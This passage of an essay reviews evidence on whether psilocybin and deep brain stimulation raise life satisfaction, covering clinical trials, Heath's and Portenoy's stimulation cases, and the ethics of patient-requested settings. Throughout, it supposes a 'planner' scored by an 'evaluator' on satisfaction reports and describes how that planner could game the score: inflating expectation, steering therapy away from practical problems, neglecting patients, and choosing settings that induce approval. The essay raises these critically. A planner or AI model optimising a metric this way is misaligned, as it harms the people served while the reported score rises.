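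Whether psilocybin raised a satisfaction score would depend on the wording of the question. Asking people "How satisfied are you?" before and after might show no change, even though nearly two-thirds would say yes if asked "Has this made you more satisfied?"

Expectations probably contributed to those answers. Schmid and Liechti (2018) point out in *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* that volunteers at Johns Hopkins were told during preparation that the session could increase their awareness and insight. More than half of the volunteers took part in religious or spiritual activities every day, so they may have been unusually ready to find meaning in the session.

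Griffiths's group later ran a larger experiment with 75 healthy volunteers interested in spiritual development. All took up meditation and related practices. One group of 25 had two sessions with a very low dose, which was practically a placebo. Two other groups of 25 had high doses, and one of those also received 35 hours of coaching instead of about 7. Six months after enrolling, both high-dose groups had improved more than the low-dose group on measures of gratitude, forgiveness, closeness to others and meaning in life.

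For each volunteer, the researchers also telephoned three people who knew them, such as relatives or colleagues, and asked them to rate qualities including the volunteer's patience, anxiety and concern for others. They too reported more improvement in the high-dose groups. This is better evidence than the volunteers' own answers, though someone who has heard a volunteer describe a profound experience isn't a neutral judge. The volunteers also completed the Satisfaction with Life Scale, but the researchers did not include it in their summary of the measures that improved markedly in both high-dose groups.

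Meaning and satisfaction may be different things. In *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* (Smigielski, Kometer and colleagues, 2019), a study at a meditation retreat, 85% of the psilocybin group ranked the experience among the ten most meaningful of their lives. Most of the placebo group compared it with something that happens once a month, once a year or once in five years. The proportion was lower in *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health*, a survey of people who took the drug on their own initiative. About 30% placed it in their top ten after two to four weeks. After two to three months the figure was 33%, but the number answering had fallen from about 1,180 to 660, and people who had good experiences may have been more willing to keep answering. About 15% ranked the experience among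 their ten most psychologically challenging.

### Changed values in the London trial

The King's trial had an inert placebo and more volunteers than the first Johns Hopkins experiment. Rucker and colleagues randomly assigned 89 healthy people to a single dose of 25 mg of psilocybin (30 people), 10 mg (30) or a placebo (29), and followed them for twelve weeks. Compass Pathways, the company developing the drug, paid for the trial. Psilocybin had no clear lasting effect on any of the tests of memory, attention, empathy and social responsibility. About two-thirds of the side effects began and ended on the day of the dose. One volunteer on 25 mg became so disinhibited that staff gave them a sedative and kept them for eleven hours, but they recovered fully.

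Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues went back to the same volunteers' data to look at personality, psychiatric symptoms and personal values. Neither dose changed personality or symptoms compared with placebo, which is unsurprising for symptoms, since the trial had excluded anyone with a history of mental illness. Values were different. On the Life Changes Inventory, people rate how much various concerns have changed since an experience, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). These were the average answers on day 85:

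| Concern | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of life | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Self-acceptance | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Concern for others | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Search for meaning | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Spirituality | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

All the differences from placebo were statistically significant except the fall in concern with worldly achievement at 25 mg. The answers on day 8 were much the same, so the reported changes did not fade over the next eleven weeks. People who had felt more oceanic boundlessness during the session tended to report larger changes.

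Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues are cautious about the inventory, with good reason. Researchers designed it for people who had nearly died, and nobody has validated it for psychedelics. It asks people how much they think they have changed, so there is no earlier answer for comparison. When the same volunteers completed separate questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility before and after the dose, their answers did not change, although many said they had come to care more about others. The Johns Hopkins follow-up at 14 months found a similar discrepancy between the changes people described and their before-and-after answers.

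### First-time users

Lyons, Spriggs and colleagues (2026) found in *Human brain changes after first psilocybin use* that well-being improved after a high dose of psilocybin. They gave 28 healthy people who had never taken a psychedelic 1 mg, too little to have a noticeable effect, and then 25 mg a month later. The volunteers filled in the Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale, which asks about the previous two weeks and runs from 14 to 70. The low dose had no detectable effect on well-being. The improvement after the high dose was 5.8 points greater than after the low dose at two weeks, and 4.7 points greater, or about 0.6 standard deviations, at one month.

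The volunteers also made fewer mistakes on part of a test of mental flexibility, and scans showed small changes in the tracts connecting the front of the brain to deeper regions. Volunteers whose brain activity became more irregular during the session tended to report more psychological insight the next day and higher well-being a month later.

An effect of 0.6 standard deviations is large for healthy people, but the 95% interval for the one-month difference is wide, from 0.1 to 9.3 points. Everyone had the low dose first, so any unrelated improvement between the first month and the second would look like an effect of the drug. Volunteers whose first session was uneventful may also have had high hopes for the second. Follow-up ended after a month, so the experiment can't show whether the gain lasted a year.

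### Patients whom other drugs have failed

The largest trials are in treatment-resistant depression, depression that has not improved enough after at least two adequate courses of antidepressants. Compass Pathways has tested COMP360, its synthetic psilocybin, in two phase 3 trials, the large studies regulators normally require before approving a drug. Both used the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), on which an interviewer scores a patient's symptoms from 0 to 60.

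In the first trial, COMP005, 258 patients took a single dose of 25 mg or a placebo. Six weeks later, depression scores had fallen 3.6 points more on psilocybin than on placebo. In the second, COMP006, 581 patients took two doses three weeks apart. The high-dose group took 25 mg each time and the comparison group took 1 mg. At week six, scores had fallen 3.8 points more in the high-dose group. If patients' scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points, this would be an effect size of 0.35, close to the 0.30 that Cipriani and colleagues found for ordinary antidepressants. The result is more impressive than it sounds, because these patients had already tried ordinary antidepressants without success and took psilocybin only twice.

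According to BioSpace's *Compass to submit psilocybin depression drug for approval imminently after stock wobbles*, 39% of COMP006 patients who took two doses of COMP360 had a clinically meaningful reduction in depression by week six. Some of them would have improved on 1 mg, so 39% isn't the proportion the drug helped. Compass announced 26-week results in July 2026, and Pinching (2026), in *Compass Pathways reports six‑month data confirming durable profile of COMP360*, described the effect as rapid and durable. BioSpace reports more specifically that the patients who had improved stayed improved. An evaluator would need to know how the average patient was doing at six months, and this result gives little information about that.

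Compass finished applying to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval of COMP360 on 9 November 2026, as Kuntz (2026) reported in *NDA Submission Complete*. The application draws on the two phase 3 trials and an earlier one, with more than 1,000 patients between them, according to Compass Pathways. The company had expected a review of one or two months because the FDA had given it a voucher under a fast-review programme. A report three days later said that the FDA had shelved the programme, although a health department spokesperson said it was continuing. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* gives 10 to 12 months as the usual length of a review, which would put a decision in the autumn of 2027, later than Compass hopes to be selling the drug. Even after approval, the Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states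 would have to reclassify COMP360 before anyone could sell it.

The FDA had still not decided by 4 December 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Everything Investors Need to Know About Compass Pathways Before the FDA Decides* (2026). The Usona Institute, a non-profit, has reportedly applied for approval of its own psilocybin for major depression more broadly. Usona has published good results from a six-week trial in 104 patients, but has not published its phase 3 data.

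### When people can tell what they took

In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the researchers are supposed to know who received the drug. Functional unblinding happens when the drug's effects reveal who took it. In the King's trial, 21 of the 30 people on 25 mg had visual hallucinations, as did 18 of the 30 on 10 mg and 2 of the 29 on placebo. Rucker and colleagues did not ask volunteers to guess what they had taken, but most must have had a fair idea.

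Unblinding can distort the results in both groups. People who know they took psilocybin may report feeling better because they expect to, while people who know they took starch may be disappointed. At King's, positive feeling fell by 5 points in the placebo group on the day of the session but not in either psilocybin group. It is hard to tell whether this was disappointment or just the effect of lying behind a curtain in eyeshades for six hours with nothing happening. All four people who did not finish the trial were in the placebo group.

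To make it harder for volunteers to tell what they have taken, researchers have used stimulants or very low doses of psilocybin for comparison, or have not told volunteers which doses they might receive. None of these methods works very well. In the experiment by Lyons and colleagues, all but one of the volunteers called the 25 mg session the most unusual state of consciousness of their lives, while most found 1 mg no more unusual than an ordinary day. Comparing two doses that people can feel would be more convincing, but at King's the 10 mg and 25 mg groups reported the same changes in values. Perhaps 10 mg is enough to produce these changes, or people may have reported them because they knew they had taken psilocybin.

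Some evidence suggests that expectation does not explain all of the reported change. *Catalyst for change*, a systematic review, covers a trial that compared psilocybin with the SSRI escitalopram in depressed patients. Patients' prior expectations significantly affected some personality changes in the escitalopram group but had no significant effect on any outcome in the psilocybin group. However, the trial had only 59 patients, and if nearly all of them had high hopes for psilocybin, differences in those hopes would predict little.

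Suppose psilocybin itself raises satisfaction by 0.3 points, knowing that one has taken it adds 0.4, and knowing that one got a placebo subtracts 0.2. A trial would then find a difference of 0.9 points. A doctor wants to know the drug's own effect, 0.3. But if a city gave psilocybin to everyone, nobody would be disappointed by a placebo, and average satisfaction would rise by 0.7, including the 0.4 from expectation. An evaluator that forecasts satisfaction reports would count that 0.4 too, and a planner could increase it by promising residents more.

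### A better life, a new standard or a new person

If expectation explains only part of the reports, and psilocybin does change what some people care about, a higher satisfaction report afterwards could mean several things.

The lasting change people report could mean that their lives are better. This is most plausible for patients, because depression makes people judge themselves harshly, and a patient who becomes more self-accepting may be seeing themselves more accurately. Erritzoe, Roseman and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure*, gave psilocybin to 20 patients with treatment-resistant depression and tested their personalities three months later. The patients had become less neurotic and more extraverted, and both changes brought them closer to the average for the general population. The study had no comparison group, but these are the changes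 we would expect from recovery. People's values also change without drugs, and people often count this as growth. A man who works less after his father's death because he has realised how little time he spends with his children may be seeing his life more accurately rather than lowering his standards.

The higher report could also come from a new standard for judging one's life. Suppose a resident rates her work at 4 and her friendships at 8, and gives them equal weight when she judges her life. Her satisfaction report is 6. After a session, she gives work a quarter of the weight and friendships three-quarters, and her report rises to 7 although her job and friends are the same. This differs from rescaling, in which people use the numbers differently, because she really is more satisfied.

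Whether she is better off depends on why her weights changed and whether she would have welcomed the change. If she had been chasing promotions she never much wanted, the change may have done her good. If the city has no decent jobs and psilocybin has stopped her from minding, the gain looks more like a report-only shift, and she may also have stopped pressing for something that would improve her life. The London results suggest the change in weights is usually modest. Concern with worldly achievement fell by only about a quarter of a point on a scale from −2 to +2, and only the 10 mg group differed clearly from placebo. But a small shift across a whole city might still put one plan ahead of another.

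The setting probably affects the direction of the change. *Secular Mysticism* traces the questionnaire that many trials use to measure mystical experience back to a 1962 experiment in which Walter Pahnke gave psilocybin or a placebo to twenty divinity students during a church sermon. The questionnaire's categories resemble those that William James and Walter Stace used to describe religious mystics. Psilocybin may not inherently make people spiritual, and volunteers may become more spiritual partly because researchers recruit spiritual people and ask them about unity and sacredness. Someone else could run the sessions with other aims. For example, a planner scored on satisfaction would have reason to make therapists talk about gratitude and acceptance rather than practical problems such as housing.

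The last possibility is that the drug has, in effect, replaced the person. If someone's values change enough, it is unclear why the new person's contentment should count as a benefit to the old one. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences change people so deeply that they can't work out beforehand how much they will value their lives afterwards. A volunteer who consents to take psilocybin may be in that position.

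This is by far the weakest of the three as a description of what usually happens, though. Personality did not change in the London trial. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a review of effects in the days and weeks after taking a psychedelic, found nine studies that had used broad personality tests. Only four found any change, and no two found the same one. Depressed patients do change more, but in the trial comparing psilocybin with the SSRI escitalopram, the changes in the two groups did not differ significantly, and hardly anyone thinks SSRIs turn patients into other people. These averages can still hide a few people who change drastically.

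The evidence favours the first reading for most patients who recover, but the second remains possible for healthy people. Researchers could learn more by asking volunteers beforehand which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would regret, then comparing those answers with how they spend their time and money months later.

### From the trials to a city average

An evaluator's forecast for healthy residents would depend heavily on which study it used. If the gain that Lyons and colleagues measured applied to life satisfaction, with a standard deviation of two points, the city's average would rise by 1.2, from 6.6 to 7.8, which is more than under either the housing plan or the original mood plan. If the evaluator instead used the Johns Hopkins study, in which quality-of-life scores did not change, the forecast would stay at 6.6. The first forecast relies on 28 people after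 one month and the second on 36 people after fourteen months, and neither group is representative of a city's population.

The evidence is better for patients, but as with SSRIs, treating them would barely raise a city's average. Compass estimates that about four million Americans have treatment-resistant depression, or roughly 1.5% of adults, so even a gain of 0.7 points for each patient would add only about 0.01 to the average. A planner trying to raise the score would therefore offer the drug to everyone else and pass over these patients, who have the strongest claim to it.

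Giving psilocybin to everyone would also include people whom researchers deliberately exclude. The King's trial turned away anyone with a psychiatric history, or with a parent, sibling or child who had one, because psychedelics can, in rare cases, set off psychosis. A few hundred cases of psychosis would barely change the average satisfaction score of a million residents. The score also wouldn't measure the kindness that a volunteer's colleagues noticed, or show whether a resident had found a better job or stopped wanting one.

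## Electrodes in the brain's reward circuit

The closest medicine has come to wireheading is deep brain stimulation (DBS) of the reward circuit, a set of connected regions that includes the nucleus accumbens and the midbrain cells that supply it with dopamine. In DBS, a surgeon passes thin wires through the skull into a chosen part of the brain and connects them under the skin to a battery near the collarbone, which sends out electrical pulses. The electrodes can act on the brain for years, and a doctor can change the strength of the stimulation in seconds, whereas nobody can adjust the effects of a psilocybin session after it ends. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, estimate that surgeons have implanted at least 300,000 of these devices. Most treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and a few stimulate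 the reward circuit.

### Rats and a lever

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University in Montreal found that rats would work to stimulate their own brains. They had noticed a rat returning to the part of an enclosure where it had received a pulse of current, so they put rats in a box with a lever that switched on a short burst of stimulation. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, near the front of the brain, averaged 742 presses an hour while the lever worked and almost stopped when it didn't. Olds later recorded rates of up to 5,000 presses an hour, and some rats kept going for a day without rest. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day to choose between a lever for food and a lever for stimulation, and some starved because they pressed for stimulation instead of food.

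Olds called these areas pleasure centres. But the presses show only that the rats would work for the current, and they may have done so for reasons other than enjoyment. Someone may scratch a mosquito bite all evening, for example, but frequent scratching doesn't mean they enjoyed the evening. Unlike rats, people can describe what the stimulation feels like.

### Robert Heath's patients

The psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients' brains at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1950. Much of this work was abusive. Many of the early patients had severe schizophrenia and could not meaningfully consent to brain surgery with speculative benefits. Some developed infections or seizures, and some died. Heath's best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and a history of suicidal depression. Heath and his colleague Charles Moan used stimulation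 to try to make him heterosexual, and arranged for a sex worker to have sex with him in the laboratory while they recorded his brain activity. They published this as a treatment in 1972.

These circumstances also weaken the evidence, because the patients depended on Heath, who already believed the septal area was a source of pleasure and decided which of their remarks to publish. Even so, what he published doesn't read like a description of bliss.

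In 1963 Heath described a man with narcolepsy who wore a three-button stimulator on his belt. The man nearly always chose the septal button, which he said felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. He said he sometimes pressed it frantically to try to reach orgasm, but he never did, which left him frustrated and nervous. A second patient, who had epilepsy, could stimulate many more places in his brain. The button he pressed most often gave him the irritating sense that he was about to remember something, and he kept pressing it to bring the memory back, even though he found another button more pleasant.

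B-19 pressed his button as many as 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the staff disconnected him. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, as well as sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, neuroscientists who study pleasure, have suggested that the electrode mainly made him want things, including more stimulation, and may itself have given him little pleasure. Nobody can check this now because the evidence is Heath's account of what one troubled patient said.

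### A patient who could turn up the current

Russell Portenoy and colleagues published a better-documented case in 1986. A middle-aged American woman had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve severe chronic pain, and she could adjust the current herself. The science writer Lone Frank retells her story in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book on DBS. The woman found the stimulation erotic, turned it up almost to full power, and spent whole days stimulating herself. She lost interest in her husband and children and often neglected to wash. She had several bouts of abnormal heart rhythm and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

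According to Portenoy's report, she was strongly aroused but did not reach orgasm, and her compulsive use later came with anxiety attacks and a feeling of detachment from herself. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, but each time she soon demanded it back.

### Wanting without liking

In Robinson and Berridge's work on dopamine, rats still enjoyed sugar after they had stopped pursuing it, which suggests how someone could press a button all day without much pleasure. Such experiments need to measure liking and wanting separately. *On the physiology of jouissance* explains that researchers judge liking from a rat's facial reactions and wanting from how hard it works for a reward. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one.

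In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein applied the facial measure to rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, one of the areas that rats will press a lever to stimulate. The current made the rats eat, but apparently not by making food more pleasant. When the experimenters put sugar solution into the rats' mouths, the current didn't make them lick their lips more, as they should have if they were enjoying it more. It did increase the movements that usually signal disgust, so the rats may have liked the food less than before.

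Brain stimulation can even make animals want something painful. In 2020, Shelley Warlow, Berridge and a colleague used laser light to activate cells in rats' amygdalas whenever the rats touched a rod that gave them an electric shock. The rats returned to touch the rod again and again, so counting touches alone would have wrongly suggested that they enjoyed the shocks.

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge describes the brain's system for liking as small, chemically specialised and easily disrupted, and the dopamine system for wanting as large and robust. Only a few tiny "hedonic hotspots" can increase liking. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rodents have such hotspots in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring ventral pallidum, and activating either structure can affect liking or wanting, depending on the exact location. In rats, the hotspot in the accumbens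 is about one cubic millimetre. Injecting an opioid drug there makes sugar more pleasant, but injecting it a short distance away makes the rat eat more without enjoying the food more.

An electrode is a crude tool for such small targets because its current affects whatever nerve fibres lie within a few millimetres, and many of these serve the wanting system. Increasing dopamine activity isn't enough to make people feel pleasure. A drive satisfies someone only if it leads to something they like and then subsides once they have it. If pressing a button only strengthens the urge to press it again, the person is never satisfied.

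These experiments explain why stimulation may fail to make people happy, but they don't show that it always fails. A rat's face is only indirect evidence of what the rat feels, and stimulating the right spot in a human brain might produce real happiness. The next case suggests that it can, at least for a few minutes.

### From 1 volt to 5

A 33-year-old German man had suffered for years from generalised anxiety and severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an illness of intrusive thoughts and repeated rituals. Surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, and the stimulation had helped. When the battery needed changing, he went to a hospital in Tübingen, where the neurologist Matthis Synofzik looked for the best setting. At each voltage, Synofzik asked him to rate his well-being, anxiety and inner tension from 1 to 10. Nautilus gives these results:

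| Voltage | Well-being | Anxiety | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 | 8 | Not much |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Some relief |
| 3 | about normal | about normal | Both men accepted this setting |
| 4 | 10 | none | He smiled broadly and compared it to being high on drugs |
| 5 | near-uncontrollable ecstasy | 7 | He called it "fantastic but a bit too much" |

His rating rose by seven points in one appointment as the voltage went from 2 to 4 volts. No antidepressant or psilocybin trial has produced an average gain close to that. But he was rating how he felt at that moment, and he might have rated his life as a whole quite differently. He also probably knew that the voltage was going up, so expectation may have contributed, though it would hardly explain why his anxiety returned at 5 volts.

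Three volts brought his mood to an ordinary level and would not drain the battery too quickly. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up, saying he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that permanent rapture might not be healthy, that moods need room to rise and fall, and that good events should still be able to feel good. The man gave in and left with the stimulator at 3 volts. After a short time he stopped coming to his check-ups and his doctors lost track of him, so it is not known how he fared or whether another doctor raised the voltage.

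### Whether a doctor should agree

Synofzik discussed the request in a 2012 article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?", with the psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer and the medical ethicist Joseph Fins. They found no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier, even healthy people. They objected on practical grounds, because nobody had shown that more happiness of this kind would benefit the patient, the risk of severe harm was real, and the treatment was expensive. According to Nautilus, the device costs $20,000, and the operation and hospital care cost another $50,000 to $100,000.

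They also argued that doctors have no duty to exceed established therapeutic settings because a patient asks, just as they don't let patients calibrate their own pacemakers. Frank replies that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. She is right about mood, and the man knew how 4 volts felt, but after only minutes at that setting he could not know what a year of it would do to him.

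Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins recommend looking at how a raised mood affects each part of a person's life, rather than setting a maximum level of happiness. The same good mood might help someone accept a dinner invitation but also lead them to sign a ruinous loan. A slightly higher stimulation setting can turn a healthy capacity for pleasure into hypomania, a mild form of mania, and then into mania.

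The Dutch ethicist Maartje Schermer has written about a harder case, in which one stimulation setting made a young woman with OCD very happy but left her compulsions unchanged. She begged her psychiatrist, Damiaan Denys, to keep the setting because she finally felt well. Denys told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched the device off.

Schermer thinks the goals of medicine don't settle the question so quickly. Doctors already care about quality of life, and on some accounts being healthy means being able to achieve one's most important aims, which could include happiness. Still, she sees reasons for limits. Surgeons' time is scarce, and other patients may need it more. Doctors also have no special training in how people should live. And even if they may offer a treatment that only makes someone happier, they don't necessarily have to.

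Doctors have a duty of beneficence, meaning a duty to do patients good, which raises the question of whether the woman was better off or only felt better. Her compulsions may still have kept her from working or seeing friends. Schermer follows the philosopher L. W. Sumner, whose version of the life-satisfaction theory counts a person's judgement of their life only if they know the facts about it and judge it by values that are really their own. Schermer thinks the woman probably would not conclude that her life had improved if she understood that a current was causing her happiness and that her compulsions were no better.

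That seems hasty. People with incurable pain know that a drug is causing their relief, but they don't usually regard the relief as an illusion. Schermer herself allows for an exception if every other treatment had failed. The woman might then have to choose between being ill and happy and being ill and miserable, and she could reasonably prefer to be happy. Denying her that happiness because it was artificial would be paternalistic. Denys had a good reason to keep looking for a setting that would also relieve her compulsions, but his refusal would be harder to defend if no such setting existed.

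### Euphoria as a side effect

Stimulation sometimes raises mood unintentionally. In 2004, Michael Okun and colleagues described a patient with OCD who became euphoric and smiled on one side of the face when they stimulated the accumbens region on the opposite side of the brain. Other patients have burst out laughing while doctors adjusted their stimulators.

The best recent evidence comes from brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which usually targets the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement and lies close to circuits involved in emotion. *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson’s Disease* covers 82 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, nine of whom (11%) developed an abnormally elevated mood because of stimulation. All 82 had seen the centre's psychiatrist, so the rate among patients in general may be lower. Earlier studies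 of this target found rates of mania or hypomania between 4% and 15%.

In one case, doctors raised the voltage at one electrode contact from 2.7 to 3.5 volts for a calm 73-year-old man who rarely spoke without prompting. About 15 minutes later he was agitated and very talkative. When they tried the setting again two weeks later, he felt euphoric, paced around the office, grabbed an examiner's leg, and waved his arms as if conducting an orchestra. Lowering the voltage ended both episodes. Another 73-year-old man slept less, spent 10 to 12 hours a day reading about Parkinson's online, and believed he was going to solve the disease. His doctors reduced the current, which left his movement poorly controlled. He turned it up again himself, and the psychiatric symptoms came back.

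An "elevated" mood can be irritable rather than happy. A 53-year-old in the same group became so irritable that he punched and broke his computer screen. The episodes lasted from half an hour to six months, and four of the five patients described in detail had them at low settings. All four had psychiatric risk factors, such as past addiction or a relative with bipolar disorder. An older report describes a 65-year-old woman with a family history of bipolar disorder who became manic and psychotic after stimulation began and needed medication to recover.

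### Asking with the current on

These side effects complicate consent. If stimulation can make someone manic, a request to leave it on may be a symptom of the mania. In a Dutch case that Albert Leentjens and colleagues published in 2004, a man with Parkinson's could move when his stimulator was on, but he was manic, ran up debts, and was not competent to make decisions about his treatment. With it off, he was competent but bedridden. His doctors couldn't find a setting that avoided both problems, so they switched the stimulator off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

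Schermer does not think that a raised mood alone makes a patient incompetent. The woman with OCD may well have understood her situation and been able to weigh it up. Schermer thinks the woman's new outlook was really her own if she identified with it while knowing how it had come about. It would be reassuring if a patient approved of the change both before and after it, but Schermer considers approval afterwards enough. Other philosophers hold that the patient must approve beforehand.

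If only later approval were required, a planner trying to raise a satisfaction score could choose a stimulation setting at which people approve of nearly everything. Requiring approval beforehand would prevent this, but some severely depressed patients would then go without treatment that could help them.

An electrode at least allows doctors to question the same person with the current on and off, which they can't do with psilocybin. The German patient was at 3 volts and in an ordinary mood when he asked for more, the day after he had felt 4 volts, so he wasn't asking because he was high. However, the electrode was in a region closely involved in wanting, and the current might have strengthened his desire for more without raising his mood. A fairer test would have had him live for some weeks at each of several safe settings, without knowing which was which, and then choose while on the lowest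 one that controlled his anxiety.

A doctor wouldn't have to agree even if the patient making the request were fully competent. Schermer points out that respect for autonomy lets patients refuse treatment but doesn't entitle them to any treatment they request.

### What DBS can do for depression

Researchers disagree about what stimulation should do for a depressed person. The neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano first tried it in Toronto in 2003, stimulating an area beneath the front of the brain that is overactive in depression. During the operation, one patient, a former nurse, suddenly felt a great calm, which she compared to finding the first shoots of spring after a long winter. The calm vanished when they switched off the current. In patients who went on to improve, the lasting benefit came gradually and involved no euphoria. Mayberg told Nautilus that she brings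 patients "from minus 10 to 0" and that the rest is up to them. One woman with a past drinking problem went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to explain that the stimulation would not have that effect.

Schlaepfer thinks that the core of depression is the loss of pleasure, so he stimulates fibres of the reward circuit directly. Mayberg warns that this will produce people who demand more and more current. Schlaepfer replies that he has never seen hypomania in patients he has treated at this target. He says that too much current makes them feel, at worst, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

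Trials with sham stimulation, in which surgeons implant the device but leave it off, have given mixed results. The largest, BROADEN, tested Mayberg's target in 90 patients. After six months, 20% of patients with the current on had responded, against 17% with it off. A Dutch trial of a different target, the fibres next to the accumbens, had better results. Researchers first spent months finding the best setting for each of 25 patients, then gave 16 of them periods of real and sham stimulation in random order. Their depression scores averaged 13.6 with the current on and 23.1 with it off. Guido van Wingen, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that it was one of the only positive controlled trials (*Deep brain stimulation reshapes emotional networks in treatment resistant depression*). However, patients may have been able to tell when the current went off, and those who had improved had reason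 to dread it. *The neuroanatomy and connectivity of the ventral striatum and ventral capsule area*, published in 2026, still describes the randomised evidence as inconsistent.

Studies without a sham group report much better results. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders* puts the average improvement in depression scores at about 47%, but that figure includes any change that would have happened without the current. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, report on 26 patients in Shanghai with electrodes that reached the accumbens and a neighbouring region. At the last follow-up, after 19 months on average, half had responded and 35% were in remission, but everyone knew that the current was on during this part of the study.

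Depression, anxiety and quality of life improved in the Shanghai patients, but their capacity for pleasure did not clearly increase once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Stimulating part of the reward circuit seems to have relieved their distress more reliably than it gave them enjoyment. This result fits Mayberg's account better than Schlaepfer's, although 26 patients are too few to decide between them.

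More accurate placement may help. Fleeting and colleagues report that long-term response rates at Mayberg's target have risen from about 50% to about 80% since surgeons began using scans of each patient's nerve fibres, and the multicentre TRANSCEND trial is now testing the method. Abbott, which makes DBS devices, told the same meeting that 172 patients had sustained improvements over five years. No one keeps a sham group going for five years, so we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from the current. In October 2026, researchers linked lasting improvement to three bundles of fibres, but they didn't test whether moving the electrodes would help, according to UA.News' *DBS improvement linked to three brain pathways*. The evidence is stronger for OCD. *Effectiveness of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant OCD* (Dufault, Potvin and Patry, 2026) found that symptoms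 fell in both randomised and other studies and that the benefit lasted at least 30 months.

All of these patients were ill, and there is some evidence that healthy people would respond differently. Fleeting and colleagues describe preliminary results in which stimulating sites connected to the brain's depression circuit helped people who had been very depressed and caused depression in people who had not been depressed at all. If these results are confirmed, giving every resident an electrode that helps depressed patients could leave many of the others worse off.

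### Ultrasound and headsets

Surgery is the main obstacle to using electrodes on healthy people, and focused ultrasound might make it unnecessary. A device outside the head sends sound waves through the skull that meet at one point, where small changes in pressure make nerve cells more or less active. Ultrasound can reach deep structures that magnetic or electrical stimulation from outside the head can't easily target.

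The trials so far are small. In 2020, Joseph Sanguinetti and colleagues aimed ultrasound at the right side of the prefrontal cortex in healthy volunteers. Their mood improved over the next half hour compared with volunteers who had a placebo treatment, but the effect was brief. *Focused ultrasound aimed deep into the brain may ease delusions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a pilot trial in which ten minutes of deep ultrasound temporarily reduced delusions in ten patients with chronic psychosis, compared with a sham session. According to Avvenire's *Ecografie e ultrasuoni* (2026), 20 minutes of ultrasound to the accumbens reduced craving for up to 90 days in people with severe opioid addiction. Craving is a form of wanting, so reducing it doesn't show that ultrasound in the same place could make anyone happy.

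Companies' plans are ahead of their results. Grey Matter Neurosciences, a Toronto company, has unveiled an ultrasound helmet for depression before any clinical trial of the device (Scott, 2026, *Grey Matter unveils depression-fighting ultrasound helmet*). The helmet has more than 2,000 ultrasound transmitters, and the company expects to start a randomised pilot in early 2027 (Curing with Sound, *Focused Ultrasound for Depression and Beyond with Grey Matter Neurosciences*). Gestala, a Chinese company, plans to treat chronic pain first and depression later (Fox News, *China’s ultrasound brain tech race heats up*). Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, has raised $252 million without saying publicly what its device will be for (Infobae, 2026, *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales*).

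Consumers can already buy a simpler device, a $495 headset from Mave Health that passes a weak current through the scalp for 20 minutes a day. The company says its early customers reported an average mood improvement of 77% after four weeks. Because these are self-reports and the company mentions no comparison group, expectation could account for much of the improvement.

### Scoring each setting

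Suppose a planner controlled the German patient's stimulator, and an evaluator scored each setting by the patient's rating of his own well-being. The planner would raise the voltage from 1 volt, find a rating of 10 at 4 volts, and stay there. Subtracting anxiety from the score wouldn't change the choice, because his anxiety was also lowest at 4 volts. Nobody knows what he would have reported after a year. The feeling might have faded, or he might have become manic. If he had become manic, he might still have rated his well-being 10 while his family hid his bank cards to limit his spending.

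An evaluator that ignored reports and counted hours of use would do worse. Portenoy's patient would look like one of the most successful users of any medical device, because she chose the device over everything else for most of the day. Her pleas to her family to take it away would be better evidence of what she wanted, but neither her hours of use nor a rating she gave with the current on would record them.

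The score also leaves out cost. At $70,000 to $120,000 each, implants for a million residents would cost $70 billion to $120 billion, and the batteries need replacing every three to five years. The residents would then depend on whoever maintained the devices. Fleeting and colleagues warn that this is already a problem for trial participants, because insurers may refuse to pay for maintenance and manufacturers may stop making parts or go out of business. If the device fails, the illness can return, and a satisfaction survey would detect this only afterward.

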